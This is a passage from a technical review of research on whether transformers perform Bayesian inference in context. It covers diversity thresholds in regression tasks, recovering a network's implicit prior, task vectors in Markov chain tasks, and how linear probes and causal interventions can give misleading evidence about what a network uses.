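The list observer ends up almost certain that the rectangle is 1–5 × 3–6, and from then on spreads its prediction over three times the true area. When the true rectangle is on the list, the two observers disagree only at first, because both become certain of it as the points spread out. The list observer gets there sooner because it has fewer candidates to rule out.

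The list observer therefore has the lower loss on the training data, and training should favour it as the ideal predictor. A network that matches the wide observer has not minimised its training loss, but it can handle rectangles that were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues' rectangle experiments cannot distinguish the two observers, because their program could draw all 784 rectangles.

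Linear regression has the same two predictors. With a finite list of weight vectors, the ideal prediction uses an average of the listed vectors, in which each vector w has a weight proportional to

exp(−Σ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ²).

The sum runs over the examples seen so far. If the weight vector is instead drawn from a standard normal distribution, ridge regression gives the ideal prediction. In the earlier example with a single weight and one data point, the ridge estimate was 0.8. If the list holds only −0.5 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.38, and more data can never raise it above 0.4.

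### A threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with both predictors. Each problem had eight weights, noise variance 0.25 and up to 16 examples. The researchers drew a list of M weight vectors before training. Every training sequence used a vector from this list, with new inputs and noise. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. The researchers tested it on vectors from the list and on new ones.

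With up to about 64 vectors in the list, the network matched the list predictor's error on listed vectors and did poorly on new ones. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. The list predictor also approaches ridge regression as the list fills the space of possible vectors, but the network did so at much shorter list lengths.

To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per vector. More repetition should make a network rely more on its list, and it did with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, the extra training moved the network's predictions closer to ridge regression. Even in the shortest training run with 2¹⁵ vectors, each vector appeared about 3,900 times, and using the list would still have lowered the training loss.

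Undertraining could produce the same pattern, so the researchers trained a smaller network for four times as long. Its threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors, did not move. The network might also have stored the list only imprecisely. To test this, they compared the transformer with a predictor that replaced each listed vector with a Gaussian cloud, using the width that gave the best results on new vectors. The transformer still did better.

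The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights, from about 2¹⁴ for eight weights to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, although the space of possible vectors grows exponentially with that number. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold.

The word "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title refers only to the training list. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer under a normal prior, so the results are evidence against inference over the list, but not against inference in general. They also provide little evidence about how the network stores what it infers. Ridge regression with eight weights needs 44 running totals (36 products of inputs and eight products of inputs with outputs), which attention could accumulate. The normal posterior also consists of 44 numbers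 (eight means and 36 variances and covariances). Above the threshold, the running totals and the posterior at a given position can each be calculated from the other.

Later work has found similar transitions in other settings. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks and also observed a change from specialised to general solutions. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, but the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that adapts them. Greater diversity narrowed the gap between familiar and new tasks for both, but only the fixed learner became markedly less accurate on the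 familiar ones.

*Universal priors* (2026) supports the other half of the claim, that networks trained on a short list of distributions use that list. Its researchers trained transformers on a few candidate distributions, chosen so that even the exact Bayesian estimator would do badly on some of them. The transformers made nearly the same estimates as that estimator. The estimator's errors were much larger than its differences from the network, so the two did not agree merely because both were accurate.

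### Recovering the prior a network has learned

These comparisons all use predictions, but different posteriors can give the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* illustrates this with a regression problem with two weights and one example. A normal prior and a prior that favours zero weights lead to posteriors with the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). For a new input of (1, −1), both give an average output of 0, but one predictive distribution has a single peak and the other has two. The original threshold experiments measured squared error on the average, which could not distinguish the two.

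The researchers therefore recover the network's distribution over the latent variable itself, using a method called predictive Monte Carlo. It needs no access to the network's activations and has four steps:

1. Give the network a prompt, which may be empty.
2. Sample a next symbol from the network's prediction, append it to the sequence, and repeat many times.
3. Estimate the latent variable from the completed sequence. For a coin this is the share of ones, for regression a least-squares fit, and for a Markov chain the table of transition frequencies.
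4. Repeat the whole procedure many times and collect the estimates.

The estimates are samples from the network's implicit prior when the prompt is empty and from its implicit posterior otherwise. The method works because a perfect predictor continues a prompt exactly as the program would, and the observed frequency in a long enough sequence from the program reveals the hidden value.

The two coin priors compared earlier would lead a network to generate different samples. From an empty prompt, a network that had learned the prior over two coins would generate long sequences with about 10% ones half the time and about 30% the other half. For a network that had learned the Beta(2, 8) prior, the distribution of the share of ones would be a smooth curve. After a prompt with six ones in ten tosses, nearly all of the first network's sequences would end up close to 30% ones, while the second's would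 scatter around 40% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. In the researchers' own test, a network trained with a uniform prior received five ones and 27 zeros, and its samples closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6, 28).

They then trained networks on urns with 12 kinds of ball, regression with eight weights and Markov chains with ten states. When the list was short (eight urns, eight weight vectors or four chains), the recovered prior matched it. As the lists grew, the recovered posterior moved from the list observer's towards the wide observer's in all three tasks. For urns, this change appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the predictions at that prompt length.

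Networks trained on lists of intermediate length (32 urns, 32 weight vectors or eight chains) first generalised, approaching the wide observer's posterior, and later moved to the list observer's. Liam Carroll and colleagues had reported the same shift for regression in 2025, using predictions. A network's strategy therefore depends on when training stops as well as on the data, so a single trained network is weak evidence about which strategy the task itself tends to produce.

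It remains unexplained why the recovered posterior matched neither observer's when the network trained on eight weight vectors received examples from a new vector. The network may follow some other rule on unfamiliar prompts, or the method for recovering the posterior may fail on them. The method requires that the network's own generated sequences behave as though the order of the observations did not matter, at least in the long run. A perfect predictor satisfies this condition, but a trained network may not, and the researchers could not check whether this one did.

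The method supports the view that networks act on a posterior, since the samples reproduce its whole shape, not just its mean. It does not show how the network encodes that posterior, because a network that tracked only counts could generate the same sequences.

### What a task vector encodes

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* addresses this question by examining the internals of two-layer transformers trained on K Markov chains, each with ten states. Such a network can use the frequencies of single symbols or of adjacent pairs. It can use either kind of frequency to predict the next symbol directly or to identify which of the K chains generated the sequence.

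Early in training, the networks predicted from the frequencies of single symbols. What they learned next depended on the number of chains, K. With fewer than about 94 chains, they learned to identify the chain. With more, they suddenly developed the circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol, a method that works for any chain. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the networks eventually switched from this general method to recall.

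The two boundaries have different causes. The lower one depends on whether the network learns the general circuit or the recall circuit faster. When the researchers slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the architecture, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up recall by giving the network the identity of the chain behind each sequence, the boundary rose tenfold. Close to the boundary, the network learned the general circuit with some random seeds and never learned it with others.

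The upper boundary seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. In a simplified version of the recall circuit, the boundary grew roughly exponentially with the size of the vector that identifies the chain. Removing one hidden layer from the part that decodes this vector lowered the boundary by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long recall takes to appear at smaller K, and a second method gave about 5,000.

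In the recall circuit, the first layer turns each adjacent pair of symbols into a code. The second attention layer averages these codes evenly over the sequence to form the task vector. The last feedforward step combines the task vector with the current symbol to produce a prediction. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain's probabilities.

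The researchers fitted linear decoders to test whether the task vector encodes the posterior over the K chains or the transition frequencies from which one could calculate it, and the results favoured the posterior. The comparison was somewhat uneven because a full table for ten states has 90 free probabilities and the networks had only 64 numbers per position, so no linear code could have held every possible table. However, the stripped-down circuit also relied on recall at low K when its task vector was large enough for the whole table.

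The result supports the view that networks encode the posterior, but the way the network computes it fits the view that they use cheap statistics. With a uniform prior, the logarithm of a chain's posterior probability after n transitions is

Σ log P(sᵢ₋₁ → sᵢ under that chain) + constant,

which is n times an average over pairs. Attention can therefore collect the evidence by averaging, without updating a belief at each step. The stripped-down circuit could also generalise when the researchers trained it on very many chains and gave it a large enough task vector. In that case it read the transition frequencies from the vector. The same circuit can thus carry a posterior or a statistic, depending on the diversity of the data.

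### Two modes in one network

In those experiments, a network mostly used one strategy at a time. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports both strategies in the same network, using tasks with six-sided biased dice, regression with six weights and Markov chains with six states. In that paper, a task vector is the average activation for one latent value after a long context, minus the average over all latent values.

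The researchers first trained networks on three latent values. In the middle layers, the activations were close to a weighted average of the three task vectors plus a code for the current symbol. The weights were never negative, summed to one, and closely tracked the exact posterior as evidence accumulated. Replacing these weights with random ones moved the predictions towards the corresponding mixture. For dice, the KL divergence from the intended prediction was 0.11 without the edit and 0.03 with it.

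Three task vectors span only a plane, whereas a six-sided die has five free probabilities, so a network can predict accurately for an unfamiliar die only if its activations leave that plane. To test whether they did, the researchers gave three main values 90% of the training sequences and divided the other 10% among a varying number of minor values. Activations for unfamiliar dice, weights and chains stayed partly in the plane when there were few minor values and became nearly perpendicular to it when there were many.

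The researchers then removed parts of the activations to test whether each mode depended on its own subspace. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the network lost.

| Task | Task-vector plane removed: main values | Task-vector plane removed: unfamiliar values | Second subspace removed: main values | Second subspace removed: unfamiliar values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
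| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Values above 100% mean the edit did more damage than removing everything the network had learned from the context. The researchers chose the second subspace by searching for one whose removal would hurt predictions for minor values, so some damage was guaranteed. But the search did not guarantee that predictions for the main values would be unaffected, and removing random directions did only 2% to 3% damage.

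The second subspace linearly encodes statistics of the context, such as how often each face has come up. On this evidence, each account of what networks encode is right about a different part of the same network. The network encodes posterior weights for the few values it has learned well, and statistics for everything else.

Increasing diversity in this study by adding minor values also left fewer training sequences for each one. When the researchers kept the number of sequences per value fixed, the change of mode disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network up to 16 times wider only delayed the change. They conclude that the amount of data per value matters, not the network's capacity. This seems to conflict with Raventós and colleagues, whose networks moved further from recall when they received more data per vector above the threshold. The two findings may be compatible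 if more data per value leads to recall only when the list is short enough to store, as the two boundaries found for Markov chains suggest. Nobody has tested this explanation on both sets of networks.

How tidy the geometry is depends on the task. In a fourth experiment, the hidden variable was a string of 20 balanced brackets scattered through random symbols. The number of brackets still open explained less than half of the variation in the activations at a given point in the string, while the full series of brackets so far explained about 97%. If the program draws all such strings with equal probability, the number still open and the position in the string are enough to predict the next bracket, so the network would be storing far more than the smallest sufficient statistic.

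### Evidence in an unfamiliar combination

Familiar symbols can also appear in a combination for which the network never learned the answer. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* tests this with 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each. Each group in the data has three symbols in random order, one for a "parent" variable and one for each of its two "children". The parent is plus or minus with equal probability, and each child independently matches it with probability p. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols and its own p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

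If p is 0.8 and one child is plus, the odds that the parent is plus are 4 to 1. If both children are plus, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the children disagree, the evidence cancels out. In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the parent after both children. The network therefore got no training in how to combine two pieces of evidence in that context, though it did in the other two.

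The networks generalised imperfectly. Their average KL divergence from the exact answers was about ten times as high at the withheld position as overall, though still far below that of a random baseline. When the two children agreed, the networks predicted odds that were not extreme enough.

The mechanism explains both the success and the shortfall. Attention averages the codes of the two children, so the plus-or-minus coordinate is the same after two pluses as after one, and zero when the children disagree. The strength of the evidence therefore has to come from the final normalisation, which divides the activation vector by its size. The codes that identify the three variables sum to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. This part of the vector is half as long after two observations as after one, so dividing by the vector's smaller size enlarges the plus-or-minus coordinate.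 If nothing else contributed to the vector's size, the coordinate would exactly double, as Bayes' rule requires for the logarithm of the odds. In the withheld context, the vector's squared size fell only 67% as much as in the other contexts, so the network gave the second child too little weight.

The researchers also raised and lowered the coordinate and looked at the predictions for both unseen variables. An observer who gives the parent probability q of being plus should give the other child probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of being plus, which is 0.68 when p and q are both 0.8. The two predictions changed together roughly as this formula requires, and the match was closest when p was 0.9.

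The experiment supports the view that networks infer a latent variable and use it, since one edit changed two predictions consistently. It also supports the view that they use simple codes, because the networks use three values and a count in place of the five beliefs that an ideal observer could hold about a parent it has not yet seen. But the test of generalisation was mild. The network had already learned all the symbols in the withheld context and how each child relates to the parent there. The researchers also kept the version of each network that came closest to the exact Bayesian answers on validation data. If those data included the withheld position, this choice favoured networks that generalised.

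### When nothing on the list fits

A list observer can predict badly when the latent value is not on its list. *A Research Question*, an undated research note, gives a hypothetical example in which a network is trained on two biased coins, with θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3, and then tested on a fair one. Each toss doubles the odds in favour of one coin, so the posterior odds are 2 to the power of the difference between the number of ones and the number of zeros. After 100 fair tosses this difference is typically about ten, which makes the odds roughly 1,000 to 1. An exact Bayesian observer is then almost certain of one of the wrong coins and predicts close to 1/3 or 2/3. It would give the correct answer, 1/2, if it kept both coins equally probable. Training hardly constrains what a network does on long balanced sequences, because they are rare in its data.

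*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) tested small transformers on such unfamiliar prompts and found them less likely than exact inference to settle on a single component of the training mixture. The paper compares this to tempered inference, which raises the probability of the observations to a power α below 1, giving the evidence less weight. With α = 0.1, the odds of 1,000 to 1 shrink to 2 to 1, and the prediction moves from 0.67 to 0.56. *Universal priors* also uses tempered posteriors, to describe transformers on sequences longer than those in training. Agarwal and colleagues' hidden Markov transformer also became less accurate beyond its training length.

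The posterior is sometimes undefined. If none of the 13 listed rectangles contained the three points, which happens for about 11% of random lists, the list observer would have to divide zero by zero. Ujváry and colleagues found that transformers can still respond sensibly in such cases by combining rules they learned separately. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* describes a way to test this with artificial languages defined by several rules. Suppose every training string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. A prompt that begins with b breaks the second rule and has probability zero under the training process, but a network could still complete it so that the numbers match. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, a closely related workshop paper, suggests that transformers learn general algorithms rather than only fitting the training mixture.

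Transformers do not reliably generalise in this way. In *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, they struggled with new combinations of familiar components, although they were large enough to represent the solution. They succeeded only when a bottleneck separated inferring the task from carrying it out. In the experiments by Mittal and colleagues, however, a similar bottleneck brought no general benefit.

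Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference "using only the training data" explains what their networks did. The restriction to training data matters because an observer with a wider prior could give the unfamiliar prompts some probability and so have a posterior. Ridge regression above the diversity threshold corresponds to such a prior, which the researchers could specify before looking at the predictions. Nobody has yet done this for new combinations of rules. Choosing a prior afterwards to fit the network's answers would explain very little, because almost any set of predictions fits some prior.

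## Does the network use what a probe can read?

When a probe recovers the posterior, the network may be using the posterior to make its predictions, or it may be making them in another way that leaves the posterior readable as a by-product.

Intervening on the encoded beliefs can show whether the network uses them. Synthetic tasks suit this test because researchers can calculate the correct output for any edited belief. In Mess3, for example, changing the encoded beliefs to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 should give the three symbols probabilities of 0.641, 0.180 and 0.180.

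### How an accurate probe can point in a useless direction

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen examine ordinary least squares, the method Shai and colleagues used to fit their probe. Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error between the probe's output and the true belief. Ridge regression adds a penalty to this error, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights.

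The difference is easiest to see along the principal directions of the activations. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the error splits into a separate problem for each one. For a single direction, let zⱼ be the activation's coordinate for sequence j and fⱼ the belief in one state, both measured from their averages. Over n sequences, the weight w minimises

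Σ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ zⱼ(w zⱼ − fⱼ) + λw = 0. Solving for w and dividing the top and bottom by n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

For the ordinary probe, λ is zero and a direction's weight is its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. Since covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, the weight equals the correlation times the belief's standard deviation, divided by the direction's. As the direction's standard deviation approaches zero, the weight grows without limit unless the correlation shrinks too. In a sample of n sequences, chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√n.

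For example, suppose a belief has a standard deviation of 0.25 across 10,000 sequences. One direction tracks the belief well, while another hardly varies and correlates with the belief only by chance.

| | Informative direction | Quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.001 |
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Correlation with the belief | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Covariance with the belief | 0.4 | 0.0000025 |
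| Ordinary weight | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Ridge weight, with λ/n = 0.01 | 0.0998 | 0.00025 |

The ordinary probe gives the quiet direction 25 times as much weight as the informative one. It still decodes the belief well because each direction contributes its weight times its activation to the probe's output. This is typically 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the informative direction and 2.5 × 0.001 = 0.0025 for the quiet one.

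The problem appears when a researcher uses the probe to edit the network. The usual edit is the smallest change in activations that moves the probe's output by the desired amount, and this change is parallel to the probe's weights. To raise the decoded belief by 0.5, the edit based on the ordinary probe moves the activations by 0.2 along the quiet direction and by 0.008 along the informative one, which is 0.4% of the informative direction's standard deviation. If later layers use only the informative direction, this edit barely changes the network's output. The edit based on the ridge probe moves the activations by 5 along the informative direction.

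When λ is very large, the ridge regression weights become proportional to the covariance between the activations and the belief, so a direction that varies widely but has nothing to do with the belief gets no weight.

### The intervention test on Mess3

Emneby and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They recorded its activations at the final LayerNorm, the normalisation step just before the output, and fitted the probes on every sequence of one to eight symbols. They used each probe to move the encoded belief from three starting points, one near each corner of the belief triangle, to 496 evenly spaced targets. The intervention error is the squared distance between the network's next-symbol probabilities after an edit and the correct ones.

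The comparison method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns from the effects of interventions, not from decoding. It looks for two directions in the network's activations that meet one condition. If the activation's coordinates along them are copied from one sequence into another, the network should predict what the ideal observer would predict for the first sequence.

| Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Angle to the DAS plane |
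|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe (λ = 0.1) | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |

The ordinary probe decodes the belief about 40 times as accurately as the ridge probe, but its intervention error is about 110 times as large. The square roots of the intervention errors give typical distances from the correct prediction of 0.46 for the ordinary probe and 0.04 for the ridge probe. For scale, the predictions for certainty about A and certainty about B are 0.93 apart. Steering with the ordinary probe had virtually no effect on the output.

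Each method defines a plane, because three beliefs that sum to one have two degrees of freedom. The table gives the larger of the two angles between planes, so the ordinary probe's plane has at least one direction almost perpendicular to the plane that DAS found. The ridge probe's plane was much closer to the DAS plane, although the researchers fitted the probe only to decode beliefs and used interventions only to choose λ.

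One direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. That variance is probably rounding error, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each activation vector and so leaves one direction with no real variation. Dropping that direction alone would probably not have repaired the probe. The researchers ran DAS on only the seven directions that held over 99.9% of the weight and found nothing that affected the output.

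Testing the probes on new data would not have exposed this failure, although it is the standard safeguard against chance correlations. When the researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the sequences, the ordinary probe still decoded the other 20% about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe and still had no effect on the output. The main fit used every possible sequence, so its small correlations cannot be sampling noise. The researchers do not identify where these correlations come from.

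These results weaken the original evidence for the belief-state claim but not the claim itself. The ordinary probe reproduced the belief triangle almost perfectly, while both planes that controlled the output gave a visibly distorted version. The sharp fractal that Shai and colleagues plotted therefore shows what information the activations contain, but is little evidence of which directions the network uses. Still, the network has a plane that encodes the belief fairly well and changes the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

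The same pattern appeared in the language model Llama-2-7B, where the researchers probed for the birth years of 8,000 people. They copied one person's activation along the probe's direction into a prompt about another person, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. Editing with the ordinary probe left the error unchanged at 13.7. The ridge probe lowered it to 7.1 and DAS to 6.4, so control was only partial. Here, a problem did show up on new data, where the ordinary probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The best ridge direction also had little overlap with the direction of greatest variance, along which activations varied about 6,700 times as much.

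### Why success near the output proves less

A usable plane was almost certain to exist where these edits were made. After the final LayerNorm, a fixed matrix turns the 64 activations into three scores, one per symbol, which a softmax converts to probabilities. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the probabilities, so only two directions in the 64-dimensional activation space can affect the prediction. Copying the coordinates along those two directions from another sequence gives exactly the network's prediction for that sequence, which is nearly correct because the network predicts well. The success of DAS on Mess3 therefore shows little beyond the network's ability to predict well.

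The ridge result is more informative because the probe was fitted without using any outputs. But it is less surprising on Mess3, where any accurate predictor has to encode the belief in its output.

The logarithmic scale of the scores could also explain the distorted triangle and the remaining intervention error. When belief is split evenly between A and B, the correct next-symbol probabilities are 0.443, 0.443 and 0.114. Averaging the logarithms of the predictions for certainty about A and certainty about B, then rescaling, gives 0.419, 0.419 and 0.161. The squared error is 0.0033, of the same order as the ridge probe's 0.00195. If the last layer encodes log-probabilities, no linear edit can follow the beliefs exactly.

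The same caution applies to evidence from training. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. The probe's decoding error at the last layer and the network's excess loss both fell smoothly, each roughly as a power law. Farrugia-Roberts claims only that the two are correlated. Better beliefs may not be the cause of better predictions, since at the last layer better predictions would make the beliefs easier to decode anyway. In one network trained for 100 million steps, the decoding error later rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching an encoding it could represent, which differed slightly from the exact beliefs.

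Edits to the last layer's output also cannot show whether a network updates its beliefs. Later positions do not attend to that output, so the edit affects only the prediction at its own position. To test updating, a researcher could edit an earlier layer and check the predictions at later positions. In RRXOR, for instance, the edit could change the first bit of a group of three in the vectors that later positions attend to. The prediction for the second bit should stay at 50:50, while the prediction for the third should flip. Shai and colleagues could not recover the RRXOR beliefs from any single layer, so the edit might have to change several layers.

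### Asking for more than a readable state

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, May 2026, later revised with new experiments) sets further requirements for claiming that a network tracks hidden states. Its two-layer networks learn hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols. Three versions of the task have the same transition probabilities but differ in how clearly each symbol reveals the state. An ideal forecaster predicts the next state correctly only 55.7% of the time in the easy version and 38.0% in the hard version.

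The method groups the activations into four clusters and matches each cluster to a hidden state. On new sequences, it then counts the transitions between clusters. If the clusters represent hidden states, the frequencies of these transitions should match the true transition probabilities. Two tests check whether the clusters also affect the output. In the swap test, replacing an activation with one from the same cluster should change the prediction less than replacing it with one from a different cluster. In the forcing test, replacing an activation with a cluster's average should move the prediction towards the symbol probabilities of the matching state.

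| Measure (KL divergence, in nats) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transition error, random labels | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Change after a swap within a cluster | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change after a swap between clusters | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance to the target state, no edit | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
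| Distance after forcing the right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance after forcing a wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

In the easy version, the untrained network did almost as well as the trained one, probably because each symbol reveals so much about the state that even a random mixture of recent symbols falls into suitable clusters. Without that comparison, the easy version would have looked like the best evidence that training had produced hidden states. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where it lowered the error for all five random seeds. In the hard version, the clusters were no better than random labels.

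If the layers are numbered in the usual way, the swap test edits the activations after the second layer, which is the last. Replacing the whole activation there gives exactly the prediction for the other sequence, so the test shows only that sequences in the same cluster have similar predictions. A graded belief would give the same result, because activations in the same cluster are close together.

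The forcing test compares the output with the prediction of an observer who is certain of the next state, a target the network cannot reach because the transition probabilities never allow such certainty. The forecast probability of the first state never exceeds 0.70, and that of the fourth never exceeds 0.25. In the easy version, even the closest possible forecasts diverge from the target by 0.2 to 0.3 on average, so the observed 0.323 is close to the minimum. The failure in the hard version is likewise evidence against the network using four discrete states, but it does not rule out graded beliefs, as Abdullah X also notes.

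### An arithmetic task where probes and interventions disagreed

Edits further from the output can give a clearer answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The input contains a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and the correct answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are 7² = 49, 500/49 = 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and 10 mod 7 = 3. Nothing is hidden in this task, so it has no posterior, but the formula gives exact intermediate quantities to look for. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in the training data.

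Probes suggested that the networks followed the formula. At the position of D, which comes last in the input, a linear probe recovered Bᴰ with an R² of 1.00, and both N/Bᴰ and its rounded value with an R² of 0.96. A linear fit to the raw inputs reached 0.25 for Bᴰ and 0.50 for the other two. But some of these quantities were almost as easy to decode before training.

To test whether the network used them, Darade and Thorat kept the original input but replaced the vectors that the answer positions read through attention from the position of D. The replacements came from a second input that differed only in N, only in B or only in D. Suppose only N differs, and the second input has N = 900, which changes the correct answer from 3 to 4. If the answer positions read N/Bᴰ from the position of D, the network's answer should also change to 4. In the experiments, changing only N or only B never altered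 the answer. Changing only D produced the second input's answer 99.84% of the time.

The answer positions therefore received information from the position of D about which digit to find, but none about N or B, even though a probe could read the quotient at D's position. Blocking the answer positions from attending to D's position in the last six of the ten layers left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking the same attention in the first two layers lowered it to 73%. A search for a smaller set of attention connections that preserved most of the accuracy found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which met only at the answer positions.

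Darade and Thorat keep their conclusion narrow because they did not work out what happens at the answer positions, where the network might still carry out the formula. For the dispute about beliefs, the result means that a quantity can be exact, linearly readable and relevant to the task even if the next step of the computation does not use it.

### When the edit misleads

Interventions can also give false results, because an edit can produce activations that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found similar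 departures from natural activations with three common methods, including DAS.

Such a departure is harmless if later layers don't use the direction it occurs in. In the example above, the ordinary probe shifted the activation along the quiet direction by 200 times the standard deviation in that direction, but this had no effect on a network that didn't use the direction. Emneby and colleagues tried to limit the risk on Mess3 by requesting only valid beliefs, but the example shows that a valid belief doesn't guarantee a natural activation.

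An edit can also activate a part of the network that normally does nothing, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 or +1 depending on the hidden state, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Copying the whole activation from a +1 sequence into a −1 sequence has no effect on the output. But copying only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers respond to the second coordinate, so the output changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal to represent the hidden state.

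High variance along the edited direction does not rule out this illusion, since natural activations also vary along the diagonal. A small edit does not rule it out either, because the edit here is shorter than the distance between the two natural activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of editing a learned direction with that of replacing the whole activation. In a language-model example from the earlier paper, editing one direction lowered the measured preference for an answer by 46.7%, while replacing that component's whole activation gave a figure of −8%. It is a warning sign when editing part of an activation has a much larger effect than replacing all of it, especially with DAS, which searches for directions with large effects.

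The effect of an edit also depends on the path it takes. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that a language model's activations for the days of the week form a loop. When they moved an activation along the loop, the predicted day changed in order. When they moved it in a straight line, it crossed the middle of the loop, and the prediction jumped between days that were not neighbours. A straight-line edit can therefore fail because it takes the wrong path, even when the network uses the representation.

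### A test for the rectangle task

Zhang and colleagues probed their rectangle networks but did not edit them, so it is still unknown whether those networks use anything like an inferred edge. A direct test would edit one edge and check the whole distribution of the next point. The table uses the three points from the first example, whose x-coordinates run from 2.3 to 3.6. It gives the ideal probability that the next point lands in each vertical strip of the grid, before and after two possible edits.

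| Strip | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Largest x-coordinate moved to 4.6 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Right edge fixed at 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The first edit corresponds to a natural set of points, so a researcher can check it against a real sequence in which (4.6, 4.8) replaces the point (3.6, 4.8). The edited network should give nearly the same prediction as the unedited network gives for that sequence, and the predicted y-coordinates should stay the same. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect. The network would need to output a full distribution, because if it predicted only an average, the correct change would be a single shift from 3.06 to 3.50, which many mechanisms could produce.

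The second edit would help to show whether the network stores probabilities for the edges or only the extreme coordinates and the number of points. Of the two, only stored probabilities could in principle represent certainty about the right edge alongside doubt about the left one, because more points make all four edges more certain together. If the edit worked, it would be good evidence for stored probabilities, but a failure would be ambiguous, because no real sequence of points leads to that combination of beliefs.

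The researcher should make these edits before the last layer and while the posterior is still uncertain, after three points rather than twenty. Adding a fourth point, such as (3.0, 5.0), would then test whether the change lasts. The chance that the fifth point lands in the strip from 4 to 5 should be 0.27 if later positions use the edited edge, and 0.07 if they recompute the extremes from the original points.

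## Do findings from synthetic tasks hold in language models?

Even a complete account of how the rectangle network works would not tell us whether a language model does anything similar with text. The main argument that it does is based on the training loss. The proof that the loss is lowest at the posterior predictive does not depend on where the sequences come from, so it applies to web pages as much as to points in a rectangle. Text also contains plenty to infer. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the English ending "-s", which can mark a plural ("trees"), a possessive ("Dylan's") or a verb ("runs"). A model that cannot tell which one it is reading will predict the next word badly, and training will push it to do better.

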